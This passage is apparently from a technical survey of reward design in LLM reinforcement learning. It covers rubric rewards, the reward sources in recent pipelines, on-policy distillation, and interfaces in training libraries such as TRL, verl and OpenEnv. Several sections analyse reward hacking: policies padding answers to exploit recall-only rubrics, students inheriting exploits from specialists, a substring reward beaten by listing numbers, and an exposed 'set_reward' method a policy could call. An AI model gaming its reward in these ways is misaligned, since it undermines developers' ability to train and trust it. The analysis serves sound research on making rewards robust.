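A policy can also exploit a rubric even when the judge applies its criteria correctly. The usual rubric reward measures how much of the desired content an answer includes and mostly ignores everything else in it. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares this to optimizing recall without precision. Recall here is the weighted share of criteria that an answer meets, and precision is the share of its sentences that are both necessary and factually correct.

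They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical prompts, with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B as the judge, and had GPT-5.4 evaluate the results. The win rate is how often GPT-5.4 preferred an answer to the starting model's when it didn't see the rubric:

| Reward | Recall | Precision | Win rate | Length relative to start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | | 1.0 |
| Standard rubric reward | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 3.8 |
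| Rubric plus two general criteria | 37.6% | 27.6% | 4.3% | 3.5 |
| Judge's overall preference | 27.5% | 47.5% | 65.4% | 1.5 |
| Recall and precision combined | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 1.5 |

Training with the standard reward improved recall by 13 points, but GPT-5.4 almost never preferred the resulting answers to the untrained model's. The decline was smaller on science prompts, where the trained model's win rate was 38.6%. Adding two criteria, that every part of the answer be necessary and every claim correct, hardly helped. Two more items carry little weight in a long rubric, and a yes-or-no verdict is the same for an answer with one unnecessary sentence as for one with thirty.

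The last row is their own reward, called FORK. A judge model splits the answer into sentences and decides which criteria each one helps to meet. Every criterion has one point to distribute, so if four sentences repeat the same advice, each gets a quarter. Sentences with too few points count as unnecessary, and the judge separately checks each sentence for factual errors. The reward is a weighted harmonic mean of precision P and recall R:

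F = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

With β = 1, an answer that meets every criterion but has 3 useful sentences out of 12 scores 2 × 0.25 × 1 / 1.25 = 0.40. An answer that meets 70% of the criteria with 4 useful sentences out of 5 scores 0.75. The standard reward would give the first answer a higher score. Raising β to 1.25 gives more weight to recall. This brought recall back to 35.8%, as high as with the standard reward, with a precision of 49.0%.

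FORK has a slightly higher win rate than the judge's overall preference (68.0% vs. 65.4%), but it covers more of the rubric. The preference reward was also trained on a comparison much like the one used to measure win rate.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separates failures like this from errors by the judge. When weak judges were used in training, the rise in reward didn't carry over to a panel of stronger judges from other model families. Using stronger judges in training reduced this problem but didn't remove it. Even then, answers became more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant, and judges that didn't see the rubric rated them worse overall. Ryu and colleagues report that the same study found that 90.2% of the criteria in RubricHub, the collection used in the medical experiment above, check that something is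 present, while only 8.6% check that something is absent. Training on such rubrics therefore rarely rewards a policy for leaving something out.

### How much of a rubric is verifiable?

Gunjal and colleagues point out that RLVR is a special case of their formula, with one criterion that a program decides. The reward in that case is verifiable because a program decides it. If a judge model decides every criterion instead, the reward is a sum of learned judgements.

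Rubrics may make judging easier by splitting it into smaller judgements. In Gunjal and colleagues' tests, rubrics helped judges of every size prefer a doctor-approved answer to an altered one, and helped small judges most. Liu, Yu and colleagues found that a rubric raised an untrained 14-billion-parameter judge's agreement with the gold judge from 41.7 to 60.9. Fine-tuning without a rubric raised it to 87.8.

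Ryu and colleagues' data suggest that judging whether an answer meets a single criterion is not always easier than judging which of two answers is better overall. They compared five candidate judges with the majority verdict of three frontier models, and all five agreed with the majority more closely on the overall comparison. For the judge they chose, the correlation was 0.85 on the overall comparison and 0.72 on single criteria. However, the test used only 40 answers, and correlations on different tasks are hard to compare.

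Errors also accumulate across the items in a rubric. Yu and colleagues' judge was right on 95.0% of criteria but got every criterion right for only 87.3% of responses, which had about three criteria each. With the same accuracy and independent errors, it would get a 20-item rubric entirely right about 36% of the time. Adding up the item scores averages out some of these errors, but not a mistake that the judge repeats across many items, which is the kind a policy can learn to exploit.

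*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a criterion's real influence is its weight multiplied by the gap between the judge's average score for answers that meet it and for answers that don't. With yes-or-no verdicts, this gap is the slope from the analysis of faulty checks. An essential criterion with a weight of 1.0 and a slope of 0.4 counts for 0.4, less than an important one with a weight of 0.7 and a slope of 0.9, which counts for 0.63. Vague criteria tend to have small slopes, so the criteria that are hardest to judge can count for much less than their assigned weights.

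Correcting the weights can make the rankings worse. When Fan and colleagues used true labels to give every criterion the same gap, the share of answer groups that a Mistral 7B judge ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. This happened partly because dividing by a small gap magnifies the noise in that criterion's scores. They got better rankings by limiting how far any single criterion can separate two answers.

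A rubric therefore makes a judgement fully verifiable only for items that code can decide without a model first extracting the value. Items that need that extraction are only partly verifiable. For the rest, the rubric divides one learned judgement into several. This is still useful because developers can see which criterion earned the points, add one for a failure they have noticed, and move items to code one at a time. If the nervous speaker had asked for at most 100 words, a program could count them, but the judge would still have to decide whether the reply acknowledges the stress.

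## How current pipelines divide tasks among reward sources

A general assistant has to solve equations, repair code and reply to nervous speakers, so its developers need several reward functions in one training pipeline. Some developers publish how they divide tasks among these functions. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, describes its approach in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) and *Olmo 3* (2025). Three Chinese companies have also published theirs: the delivery company Meituan in *Introducing LongCat-Flash-Thinking* (2025), StepFun in *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) and DeepSeek in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Nvidia's latest account is *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026).

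| Model | Task | Reward source | How it is made |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, January 2025 | general requests | preference pairs for DPO | GPT-4o labels them |
| | mathematics, exact constraints | programmatic checks | code |
| LongCat-Flash-Thinking, September 2025 | creative writing, knowledge questions | scalar reward model | trained on preferences from people and models |
| | science and mathematics | answer verifier | language model that reasons before its verdict |
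| Olmo 3, December 2025 | code | test cases | code |
| Step 3.5 Flash, February 2026 | logic, code, instruction following | programmatic checks | code |
| | science and mathematics | answer verifier | language model |
| | open-ended requests | pairwise judge model | fine-tuned, then trained by reinforcement learning on preference pairs |
| | research reports | rubric | judge model decides each criterion |
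| DeepSeek-V4, April 2026 | tasks that are easy to verify | rules and test cases | code |
| | tasks that are hard to verify | the policy as judge, with rubrics | trained jointly with the policy's other skills |
| Nemotron 3.5, October 2026 | competitive programming | test programs | code |
| | preference tasks | reward model | learned |

The developers all score code by running it. Nvidia's competitive-programming tasks, for example, include 2,847 training problems from past contests, each with a validated test program. Meituan and StepFun both use a language model to compare answers to scientific questions with reference answers. The developers differ in how they score open-ended requests. Meituan trains a scalar reward model much as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, StepFun has a judge model compare answers in pairs, and DeepSeek has the policy judge its own outputs.

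They also differ in what they count as "verifiable". Meituan puts knowledge questions, many of which have one right answer, in the same non-verifiable group as creative writing. Ai2 includes general chat in the verifiable rewards for Olmo 3, and Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a single RLVR stage that covers chat and safety along with mathematics and code. No program can decide whether a chat reply is good, so some of these verifiers must be models. In 2024 the name RLVR meant that code computed the reward, but now the reward can also come from a model.

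OLMo 2 used scalar reward models only to provide the starting weights for PPO's value model. Ai2 first had GPT-4o rate answers for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following, and trained the policy on the resulting pairs with DPO. It then trained reward models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on preference data. In the RLVR stage that followed, programmatic checks supplied the reward. For the 1- and 32-billion-parameter versions, Ai2 used GRPO, which *2 OLMo 2 Furious* describes as removing the need for a reward model. GRPO actually removes the value model, so these versions did not need a reward model to initialize it.

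All five developers release their models' weights. Closed laboratories such as OpenAI disclose much less about their rewards. DeepSeek's short model card (DeepSeek, 2026) describes the phase after pretraining only as training on question-and-answer pairs and doesn't mention rewards. Without the longer technical report, outsiders would not know that the policy had judged its own outputs.

### Step 3.5 Flash

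Step 3.5 Flash has 196 billion parameters, with 11 billion active per token. StepFun starts with supervised fine-tuning on a broad mixture of tasks, then uses reinforcement learning to train separate expert models for areas such as mathematics, code, tool use and human preference. It merges these experts into one model and continues reinforcement learning on the merged model.

For science and mathematics, StepFun compared answer verifiers with plain Math-Verify over 450 training steps on an internal model. The answer verifiers did 2.0% better on average. This is close to the small gap Aggarwal and colleagues found on competition problems with easily parsed answers, and far below the gap they found on complex answers. StepFun keeps only scientific questions with a unique, determinable answer, which may explain why its gap was also small.

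StepFun also measured the error rate of the tests in its own benchmark of 53 programming-contest problems. The tests include small cases, large random ones, and edge cases built from submissions that contest users had broken. They accepted every correct submission StepFun tried and rejected 92.45% of the incorrect ones. (This equals 49 out of 53, so StepFun probably tried one incorrect submission per problem, and four got through.) If these tests were used as a reward and only a tenth of the policy's programs were correct, about 40% of the accepted programs would be wrong. The real share might be lower, because contest submissions are often nearly right, while a weak policy's mistakes are easier to catch.

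A learned model supplies some of the rewards even on tasks that a program scores. When a rollout reaches the length limit, it has no final answer to check, and giving it a reward of zero would treat an unfinished solution as a wrong one. StepFun instead uses the value model's prediction at the cutoff as the reward. StepFun reports that training stays stable with this method even when 20% of rollouts are cut off.

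For open-ended requests, the judge model compares each rollout with one fixed reference response to the same prompt. The reward depends on beating this response, rather than matching it as with a reference answer in mathematics. The judge reasons about the two responses and scores its confidence that the policy's response wins. The software converts this score into a Bradley–Terry win rate, which it uses as the reward. StepFun samples eight rollouts per prompt for these tasks, so each prompt needs 8 comparisons, instead of the 28 needed to compare every pair of rollouts.

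If the conversion is the usual sigmoid function, a confidence score of 1 gives a reward of 0.73. StepFun discourages long responses by subtracting a penalty from the score before this conversion, so a penalty of 0.5 would lower the reward to 0.62. Responses with invented citations, overconfident claims or inconsistent language get a reward of zero.

Once the policy has clearly overtaken a fixed reference, further improvement adds little to the reward. Raising the score from 0 to 1 adds 0.23, but raising it from 3 to 4 adds only 0.03. Razin and colleagues showed that rewards bunched together like this can slow learning even if the ranking is accurate. The flattening also limits how much a policy can gain by exploiting the judge. A developer who wanted a wider spread could replace the reference with a stronger response.

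StepFun trains the judge with reinforcement learning on preference pairs, using the same kind of loss as for a scalar reward model. Chen, Zhao and colleagues found that rewarding only the verdict made the judge's reasons less accurate, and StepFun's method carries the same risk. To counter it, StepFun uses MetaRM, a second verifier that checks the judge's reasoning and lowers the judge's reward if flawed logic led to the right preference. DeepSeek-GRM instead uses its meta reward model after the judge has been trained, to discard weak assessments. In StepFun's 200-step test on an internal model, the judge with MetaRM did 0.5 to 3% better than the judge without it on every benchmark. The smallest gains could be chance, and 200 steps is too short to rule out later hacking. When Liu, Yu and colleagues trained policies against reasoning judges, the policies' gold scores rose sharply only after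 700 to 1,000 steps.

The expert models that act as agents have their own rewards. For search tasks, a language model scores how well the entities in the answer match the expected ones. For research reports, a judge model marks each rubric criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or unsatisfied. StepFun found that the "partially satisfied" verdict often disagreed with what experts preferred, so it converts the three verdicts into two reward values and reports faster progress as a result. Yu, Wang and colleagues instead gave half credit for partially satisfied criteria.

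### DeepSeek's policy as its own judge

DeepSeek used two learned reward models for R1 but stopped using scalar reward models for V4. Rules and test cases still score the tasks that are easy to verify. For the rest, DeepSeek prepared prompts with rubrics, and the policy itself scores the rollouts as a generative reward model. Reinforcement learning trains the policy to judge and to answer together.

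DeepSeek doesn't specify how it rewards V4's judging. DeepSeek-GRM based the reward on whether the judge's scores picked the answer that the preference label favoured. A similar reward would fit V4, since its judge still learns from a small and varied set of human annotations.

Training a model to solve problems and to judge answers at the same time makes sense, because learning to solve problems barely improved the judgement of Chen, Wang and colleagues' small model. Sharing one network also saves the memory a separate judge would need, and it keeps the judge up to date as the policy's outputs change. Ziegler and colleagues got that last benefit by repeatedly retraining their reward model.

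The reward function then changes with every update, so the same response can get different scores a week apart. GRPO corrects for part of this by subtracting the group's mean score, which cancels any increase that applies equally to all responses. It doesn't cancel an increase for only one style of response, and a network that judges its own writing could easily start to favor one style. Cooper also updated its verifier during training, but it used a program to anchor the verifier to correct answers. On open-ended tasks, V4's judge has only the human annotations and the rubrics to anchor it.

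DeepSeek calls the resulting scores highly robust and says the method performs better with little annotation. Its description of the judge includes no measurements to support either claim, such as a comparison with a scalar reward model trained on the same labels. V4's benchmark results can't isolate the judge's effect, because DeepSeek also changed the architecture, pretraining data and final training stage in the same release.

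The reward in V4 also controls how long the model reasons. The model has three modes, from quick replies to maximum effort, and DeepSeek trained separate specialists for them with different length penalties and context limits. The same correct answer can therefore earn different rewards in different modes, depending on its length.

### One mixed stage or many specialists

When tasks have different reward functions, developers have to decide whether to train on them together. Nvidia has moved towards a single stage. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes reinforcement learning in many environments at once, followed by a separate RLHF stage. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes three stages, with verifiable rewards first, then software engineering, then RLHF. Nvidia separated software engineering because its rollouts take much longer to generate and would have delayed the others. Two months later,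 Nemotron 3 Ultra used one stage for everything, with 16 rollouts per prompt and a batch size of 8,192, at least 16 times InstructGPT's. In Nemotron 3.5, RLVR and RLHF run together, and the software sends each rollout to the verifier or reward model for its environment.

Nvidia argues that when tasks are mixed, every update reflects the full range, so the policy is less likely to get worse at one task while it improves at another. The smaller Tülu 3 model got worse on safety in this way.

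Mixing also keeps learned rewards and programmatic checks active at the same time. DeepSeek used both together only briefly in R1's last stage, because of the risk of reward hacking. For V4, it replaced the mixed stage by training a separate specialist for each domain, such as mathematics, coding or instruction following, and then combining more than ten of them into one model.

### On-policy distillation

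DeepSeek combines the specialists through *on-policy distillation*. Distillation means training one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. In the on-policy version, the student writes the rollouts and the teachers supply probabilities for the tokens that the student might have written at each point. The loss adds up the KL divergences of the student π_θ from N teachers π_1 to π_N, with weights w that reflect each teacher's importance:

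L(θ) = w₁ × KL(π_θ ‖ π_1) + … + w_N × KL(π_θ ‖ π_N)

DeepSeek explains that the student learns from the specialist relevant to the task, so training on a mathematics problem moves it closer to the mathematics specialist. The divergence is called *reverse KL* because it averages over the student's outputs instead of the teacher's. It is large when the student often writes something that the teacher would rarely write.

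Reducing this loss is equivalent to reinforcement learning with a reward for each token, namely

ln(π_E(token | text so far) / π_θ(token | text so far))

where π_E is the teacher. Suppose the student is solving the problem about Mrs. Lim's milk and has written "She earned $". It gives the next token "616" a probability of 0.6 and "176" a probability of 0.4, while the teacher gives them 0.95 and 0.05. The reward is ln(0.95/0.6), about +0.46, for writing "616", and ln(0.05/0.4), about −2.08, for writing "176". The average is 0.6 × 0.46 − 0.4 × 2.08, about −0.56, and the KL divergence at this point is the same number without the minus sign. It reaches zero when the student's probabilities match the teacher's.

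This signal is much more informative than the one in basic GRPO, which gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. The penalty here falls mostly on the token where the student departs from what the teacher would have generated.

Earlier systems often used the log-ratio of the sampled token as its advantage and left the rest of the reinforcement-learning software unchanged. DeepSeek found that this makes the gradients noisy and often destabilizes training. In the example, the noise arises because one sample gives either +0.46 or −2.08, when the average is −0.56. DeepSeek therefore computes the divergence over the full vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens at every position, so the student learns about "616" even in a rollout where it wrote "176". This takes substantial computing resources with trillion-parameter teachers, and DeepSeek had to build special software for it.

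The per-token reward is closely related to DPO's implicit reward. Let π_ref be the model from which the specialist started. The log-ratio then splits into two parts:

ln(π_E / π_θ) = ln(π_E / π_ref) − ln(π_θ / π_ref)

The first part is the teacher's implicit reward with β set to 1, and the second is the usual KL penalty on the student. The derivation of DPO shows that if a specialist had reached the exact optimum of its KL-penalized objective, copying it would be the same as maximizing that objective directly. Real specialists stop short of the optimum, so the student learns to copy the policy each one reached in training.

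In this loss, the student's reward comes from the specialists' probabilities, not from a verifier or judge, so reward functions affect the student only through the specialists. The student gets no reward for an output that would exploit a flaw in the judge if no specialist would produce it, so this stage doesn't encourage the student to search for new exploits. It can still learn exploits from the specialists. For example, if the writing specialist learned to end responses with self-praise because its judge scored them higher, it gives such endings a high probability, and the student gets a positive reward for writing them. An engineer who watched only the final stage would see the student getting closer to its teachers, with no suspiciously high rewards.

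Distillation also penalizes the student for solving a problem correctly by a route that the mathematics specialist would rarely take, because the teacher's probabilities count against that route. A programmatic check on the answer would pass the solution. Distillation alone therefore gives the student little training signal for surpassing its best teacher in any one domain.

StepFun merges its experts more simply, through supervised fine-tuning. The experts write solutions, StepFun filters out those with faults such as mixed languages or needless reasoning, and the student trains on the rest. This teaches the student to continue an expert's text but not to recover from its own mistakes. On-policy distillation does teach that recovery, because the student writes the rollouts. StepFun then runs further reinforcement learning on the merged model, so the final model still learns directly from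 StepFun's checks and judges.

DeepSeek says that its method avoids the loss of performance that often comes with mixed reinforcement learning, whereas Nvidia mixes its tasks to prevent such losses. The two claims are compatible because Nvidia is comparing mixed training with training on tasks one after another, while DeepSeek is comparing it with training specialists separately and distilling them into one model. A direct test would train the same base model with the same reward functions, once on mixed tasks and once through separate specialists. DeepSeek's account of the change gives no figures from such a test. Separate specialists make a faulty reward function easier to correct. The developer can repair it, retrain only the specialist that learned from it and repeat the distillation, whereas a mixed run would have to restart from a checkpoint saved before the faulty reward affected it.

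## How training libraries represent the reward

Developers can fix a faulty reward function more easily if they can replace it without changing the rest of the training software. Whether they can do this depends on where the trainer, the program that runs the training loop, gets the reward.

A PPO trainer built on InstructGPT's design keeps the reward model in memory as a neural network, along with the policy, the reference model and the value model. A DPO trainer takes no reward model, because it trains on labeled pairs and the reward is implicit in its loss. TRL's GRPO trainer has an argument called `reward_funcs`, which, according to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, can be a Python function, a reward model or a list that mixes the two. The trainer adds up the scores, with weights if the developer supplies them, so it can combine a scalar reward model with a string match.

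The trainer list in Hugging Face's *TRL* marks PPO, the algorithm that made reward models look essential, as experimental. The trainer for scalar reward models is stable, as are those for GRPO and DPO.

verl, an open-source library from ByteDance, already passed the reward to its PPO trainer as a function in 2025. verl's *Trainer Interface* lists one function for training and another for validation. The current default, which Ding, in *Reward Loop*, describes, puts a *reward manager* in between, which takes the outputs one at a time and calls the scoring function on each. Some of the old vocabulary remains. In verl's source code, the reference answer to a problem sits in a data field called `reward_model`, even if the scorer is a string match.

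Other libraries attach the reward to an *environment*, the software that the policy acts in, which holds the task, the tools and whatever the policy has changed so far. In Prime Intellect's library verifiers, an environment has a dataset and a `Rubric`, which Prime Intellect's *Environments* defines as a container of reward functions and their weights. A `Rubric` may therefore hold only a string match. In OpenEnv, an open-source framework for environments, the environment computes the reward itself, according to Hugging Face's *OpenEnv documentation*. Across the six frameworks in which *the ultimate guide to rl environments* builds the same environment, the reward arrives after each tool call, after each step or at the end of the task, or comes from a separate scoring function.

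| Trainer or library | What supplies the reward |
|---|---|
| PPO trainer, InstructGPT's design | a reward model |
| DPO trainer | nothing, only labeled pairs |
| TRL's GRPO trainer | a list of functions or reward models |
| verl | a function that scores one output at a time |
| verifiers, older interface | functions in the environment's `Rubric` |
| OpenEnv | the environment |

### One function, two scorers

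A reward function in TRL receives lists of prompts and completions (TRL's word for outputs), along with any other dataset columns. It must return one number per completion. The first function below compares the last number in each output with the reference answer, much like Tülu 3's check. The second uses a judge model.

```python
import re

def string_match(prompts, completions, answer, **kwargs):
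    scores = []
    for output, target in zip(completions, answer):
        numbers = re.findall(r"\d+", output)
        scores.append(float(numbers[-1:] == [target]))
    return scores

def judge(prompts, completions, answer, **kwargs):
    scores = []
    for prompt, output, target in zip(prompts, completions, answer):
        assessment = ask_model(
            f"Problem: {prompt}\nReference answer: {target}\n"
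            f"Proposed solution: {output}\n"
            "Assess the solution, then write only yes or no on the last line."
        )
        last_line = assessment.strip().split("\n")[-1]
        scores.append(float(last_line.strip().lower() == "yes"))
    return scores
```

Here `ask_model` stands for the code that sends text to the judge. For the problem about Mrs. Lim's milk, `answer` contains "616", and both functions should give "She earned $616" a score of 1. If the output is "She earned $616.00", the string match returns 0 because the last run of digits is "00", but a competent judge would probably still return 1. Both functions return a list of numbers, which the trainer handles the same way.

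verl's version handles one output at a time. Its scoring function takes the name of the dataset, the output text, the reference answer and any extra information, and Ding uses the same arguments for a string match and for a call to a model.

A reward stored only as a number doesn't show whether the scoring worked. In verl, an output gets 0 if the scorer exceeds a time limit set by the developer. Ding's example judge also returns 0 when the code can't read the judge's verdict. A correct output that gets 0 for either reason is a false rejection.

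TRL also lets a reward function return `None` for outputs it isn't meant to score, so one run can mix mathematics and programming, with each function skipping the other's tasks. But in Hugging Face's own example, the dataset labels its programming tasks "code" while the function that should score them checks for "coding", so both functions return `None` for every programming task. An older version of the page, *GRPO Trainer*, has the same bug. TRL skips missing values when it adds up scores, and an empty sum is zero. Unless the trainer handles this case separately, all rollouts for those tasks get the same reward and the policy learns nothing from them.

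### Five harder cases

Some of the rewards in current pipelines need more than one number per finished output.

| Case | Does the function fit? | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards for single tokens or steps | no | room for more than one number per output |
| Comparison within a group | sometimes | a guarantee that the whole group arrives together |
| Multi-turn task with state | yes, with an added argument | the state, which the text may not reveal |
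| Judge trained with the policy | for scoring, but not for training the judge | a way to return the judge's text |
| Teacher's token distribution | no | access to probabilities during the update |

A reward model that scores each reasoning step, like the one DeepSeek tried in *DeepSeekMath*, produces several scores for one output. TRL's reward function can't return them. verl's older reward manager stores rewards in a table with a cell for every token, but it writes the reward function's single score into the last token's cell and leaves the others at zero. A developer could write a custom manager of the older type to fill in the other cells, but would also have to change the algorithm, because basic GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage.

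A reward function that compares rollouts for the same prompt needs the whole group. TRL passes lists of outputs, so a function could sort them by prompt and compare them, but the documentation doesn't guarantee that all the rollouts for a prompt will arrive in the same call. When training runs on several GPUs, a group could be split between them. verl's standard function receives a single output, so it can't make such comparisons. The older verifiers interface handles them best, because a function that takes `completions` instead of `completion` gets the whole group and returns a list of scores. Prime Intellect's example adds 0.2 to the reward of any response that is unique in its group. StepFun's judge doesn't need the group, because it compares each rollout with a fixed response that can be stored in the dataset.

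The text of a multi-turn task may not contain the information needed to score it. Whether an agent submitted a web form, for instance, is a fact about the website. TRL therefore added an argument that passes the environments to the reward function, one per rollout. In the Wordle example from Hugging Face's *OpenEnv Integration for Training LLMs with Environments*, the environment does the scoring. It records 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, and the reward function is one line that reads the stored number. verl's built-in managers, by contrast, use only the last output sequence when a rollout has several, so a scorer could miss a mistake the agent made earlier.

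The length limit matters more in multi-turn tasks because TRL counts every token in the conversation toward it, including tool results. The default is 256 tokens, which cut off every rollout in Verma's first attempt at an arithmetic puzzle.

The reward function can still return the score from a judge that trains along with the policy, as in DeepSeek-V4. But training the judge requires the text it wrote, the probabilities of its tokens and a reward for its judgement. The function returns only the score, so a developer has to pass the rest to the trainer another way. Cooper has a similar problem because it updates its verifier on a new pair of answers at every step.

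On-policy distillation is the hardest method to represent as a score for a finished text. Rewarding only the sampled tokens reduces it to the first case, but DeepSeek compares full distributions instead. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, an output of 1,000 tokens has 100 million teacher probabilities. Fireworks AI's *Notes on DeepSeek-V4* explains that DeepSeek avoids storing them by keeping the teacher's last hidden representation for each token, typically a few thousand numbers, and recomputing the probabilities when it needs them. TRL puts distillation in separate trainers. Hugging Face's *TRL* announces that one of these, which matches the teacher's full distribution, recently became stable.

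### TRL's case for duplicated code

Cases like these support Hugging Face's preference for few abstractions in TRL. In the TRL v1.0 announcement, Hugging Face says that an abstraction built around the original reward model would have become obsolete twice.

In its TRL library, Hugging Face prefers separate implementations to shared parent classes. DPO and KTO both learn from a fixed dataset, but Hugging Face advises against writing a common `OfflineTrainer` class for them while the future of either method is uncertain. Each trainer has its own copy of the common code instead. Large parts of the trainers for GRPO and RLOO, a related algorithm, match almost line for line. The developers keep the copies as similar as possible so that any difference between two files likely reflects a real difference between the methods.

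TRL also separates stable code from experimental code. It has more than 75 post-training methods, and most are too new to know whether they will last. The experimental ones can change at any time. The stable ones follow semantic versioning, a convention in which a change that breaks existing programs requires a new major version number. A method moves to the stable layer if enough people use it to justify the work of maintaining it. Hugging Face adopted this policy after other projects, including Unsloth and Axolotl, had built on TRL's trainers. By then, even renaming an argument could have broken software used by thousands of people.

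Hugging Face's main evidence against early abstraction is TRL's own `Judge` class, which was meant to unify the ways of evaluating outputs. Hugging Face reports that the class was never really used, because it didn't match how people evaluated models and only added a layer of code. It is still in the library, mostly as a leftover.

This is a fair example, but only one, and TRL also contains a counterexample. The `reward_funcs` argument is a shared abstraction that has lasted, and Hugging Face also uses it for RLOO. In the older documentation, TRL passed a reward function the prompts, the completions and the dataset's columns. By June 2026, it also passed token IDs, the trainer's state, logging tools and environments. Functions that accept unknown arguments through `**kwargs`, as Hugging Face advises and the code above does, can ignore the additions. The claim about becoming obsolete twice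 holds for software that expects a neural network, but a function that turns text into a number would have worked for PPO, been unnecessary for DPO and worked again for RLVR.

### The case for shared interfaces

Without a common format, developers can't easily reuse each other's scorers. Hugging Face's *Rubrics* gives this as a reason for adding reward classes to OpenEnv, where every environment author had previously invented a different form for the reward function. *RFC 004* (Darktex, 2025), the design proposal, defines a base class whose main method takes an action and an observation and returns a number. It also includes ready-made classes for weighted sums, gates and a judge model. OpenEnv's developers proposed the judge class, `LLMJudge`, a few months before Hugging Face described TRL's `Judge` class as a mistake. `LLMJudge` may do better because it returns a number like any other scorer,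 so an environment author can later replace it with code.

Prime Intellect adds that training and evaluation both need a dataset, a program that runs the model, and scoring rules. An environment written once can therefore serve both, and developers can share it as an ordinary Python package. In verl, reward functions can reach any number of reward models through one address, and the library spreads the requests among them.

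In July 2025, Griggs and Moritz, who were developing a competing library, judged in *Open Source RL Libraries for LLMs* that TRL's small number of internal interfaces made it simpler but less adaptable than its competitors. They noted that its lack of support for multi-turn environments had led others to write libraries such as `verifiers`. TRL has since added support for environments, though Hugging Face warns that this feature may change or be removed.

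Shared interfaces also have a drawback, since changes to them can disrupt the code that depends on them. In verifiers, Prime Intellect has deprecated the `Rubric` interface described above and says it will remove it, and its *Reference* lists a new set of classes built around tasksets and harnesses. *verifiers 0.4.1* (Brown, 2026) records the start of three version series in about three months, from 0.2 in July to 0.4 in October 2026. Anyone who built environments on the older classes will have to rewrite some of their code, which is the kind of disruption Hugging Face warns about.

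Fireworks AI also observes that methods keep changing, but recommends a different division of labour. It argues that DeepSeek-V4 shows fixed training recipes are no longer enough, and that researchers should write their own loop to sample outputs, judge them and update the policy, while a platform handles the hardware, checkpoints and scaling. In this view, the platform shouldn't depend on whether the feedback came from a unit test, a rubric, a person or a judge model. Fireworks sells such a platform, and its post contains no measurements comparing the two approaches.

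The argument works well for rewards that someone only reads, but it fits DeepSeek-V4 less well. If the judge is also learning, its assessments become training data, so whoever writes the loop has to treat them differently from the result of a unit test. Fireworks concedes that distillation over the full vocabulary would need functions that most platforms don't offer. Researchers can put such code in a programmable loop, but they still have to write it.

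Hugging Face mentions a drawback of duplicating code but doesn't measure it. Suppose ten trainers contain copies of the same code, and an engineer fixing a bug has a 98% chance of correcting each copy properly. If the chances are independent, there is an 18% chance that at least one copy will still be wrong. In reward code, such a bug is easy to mistake for slow learning. If the trainers share the code instead, a change made for one algorithm can alter the other nine.

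Whether libraries should share code or keep separate copies depends on what the code does. Researchers may modify two optimization algorithms in different ways, so keeping separate copies is reasonable. But whether "616.00" equals 616 doesn't depend on the optimizer, so there is little reason to maintain several versions of the code that checks this. Libraries already share such code. The verifiers library uses Math-Verify in its mathematics scorer, and verl's documentation describes a reward manager suited to Math-Verify. Math-Verify's false rejections therefore affect users of both libraries, but a single correction can also reach all of them.

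A common interface doesn't make a scorer more accurate. In Prime Intellect's introductory example, the questions are 2 + 2 and 3 × 5, and the reward is 1 if the reference answer appears anywhere in the response. A policy could earn full reward on both by listing the whole numbers from 1 to 15.

### What a scorer may see

An interface also determines what information the scorer receives. verl's older manager converts the entire output to text, so a scorer for a reasoning model receives the chain of thought, the reasoning that the model writes before its answer. TRL also passes the completion. Developers who want to score only the answer have to remove the reasoning themselves.

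OpenAI, by contrast, stated in September 2026 that its automated graders do not see the chain of thought during reinforcement learning. One argument for hiding it is that a grader with access to the reasoning can reward reasoning that merely looks good. The policy may then learn to write reasoning that scores well, which would make the reasoning less useful to people who read it to find out what the model is doing. DeepSeek had a similar motive for having R1's helpfulness model score only the final answer.

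If the grader doesn't see the reasoning, it can't detect when a correct answer rests on a mistake. Training still affects the hidden reasoning, because a high score for the answer reinforces all the reasoning that came before it.

The separation can fail for technical reasons too. verl's manager removes special tokens when it converts an output to text. If a model's tokenizer marks the end of the reasoning with such a token, the marker disappears and the scorer can't locate the start of the answer. TRL also passes token IDs to the reward function, which helps because the function can look for the marker before converting anything to text.

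The information a scorer should see also differs between scorers in the same pipeline. Zhao and colleagues made an answer verifier harder to fool by hiding the question, and Yu, Wang and colleagues hid the target value from the model that extracted an answer. In the older verifiers interface, the first line of a reward function names its inputs, so a reviewer can see that it reads, say, only the completion and the reference answer. This is useful documentation but gives weak protection, because a function can also take `state`, which contains the full rollout and which other reward functions can modify. In Prime Intellect's own example, one function stores a similarity score in `state` for the next to read, so the result depends on the order in which they run.

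TRL turns every public method of an environment, except the one that resets it, into a tool that the policy can call. By convention, a Python method is public unless its name starts with an underscore. A developer who writes a documented helper called `set_reward` and forgets the underscore could therefore let the policy set its own reward.

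## Running reward computation during training

A reward function that takes one line in the trainer's code may need a CPU core for a few milliseconds, a sandbox for half a minute or a group of GPUs for the whole run. *RollPacker* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) measured scoring time when verl trained a 14-billion-parameter model with GRPO on 32 GPUs. Scoring took 5% of each step's time for mathematics, 13% for code and 7% for tasks scored by a small judge model. Generating the rollouts took about 70%.

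| Reward | Where it runs | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| String match or parser | CPU | expressions that are hard to simplify |
| Test cases | CPU, inside a sandbox | starting containers, programs that never finish |
| Scalar reward model | GPU, one pass per output | long outputs |
| Judge model or answer verifier | GPU, one token at a time | long assessments |
| Rubric | GPU for judged items, CPU for coded ones | the number of separate calls |

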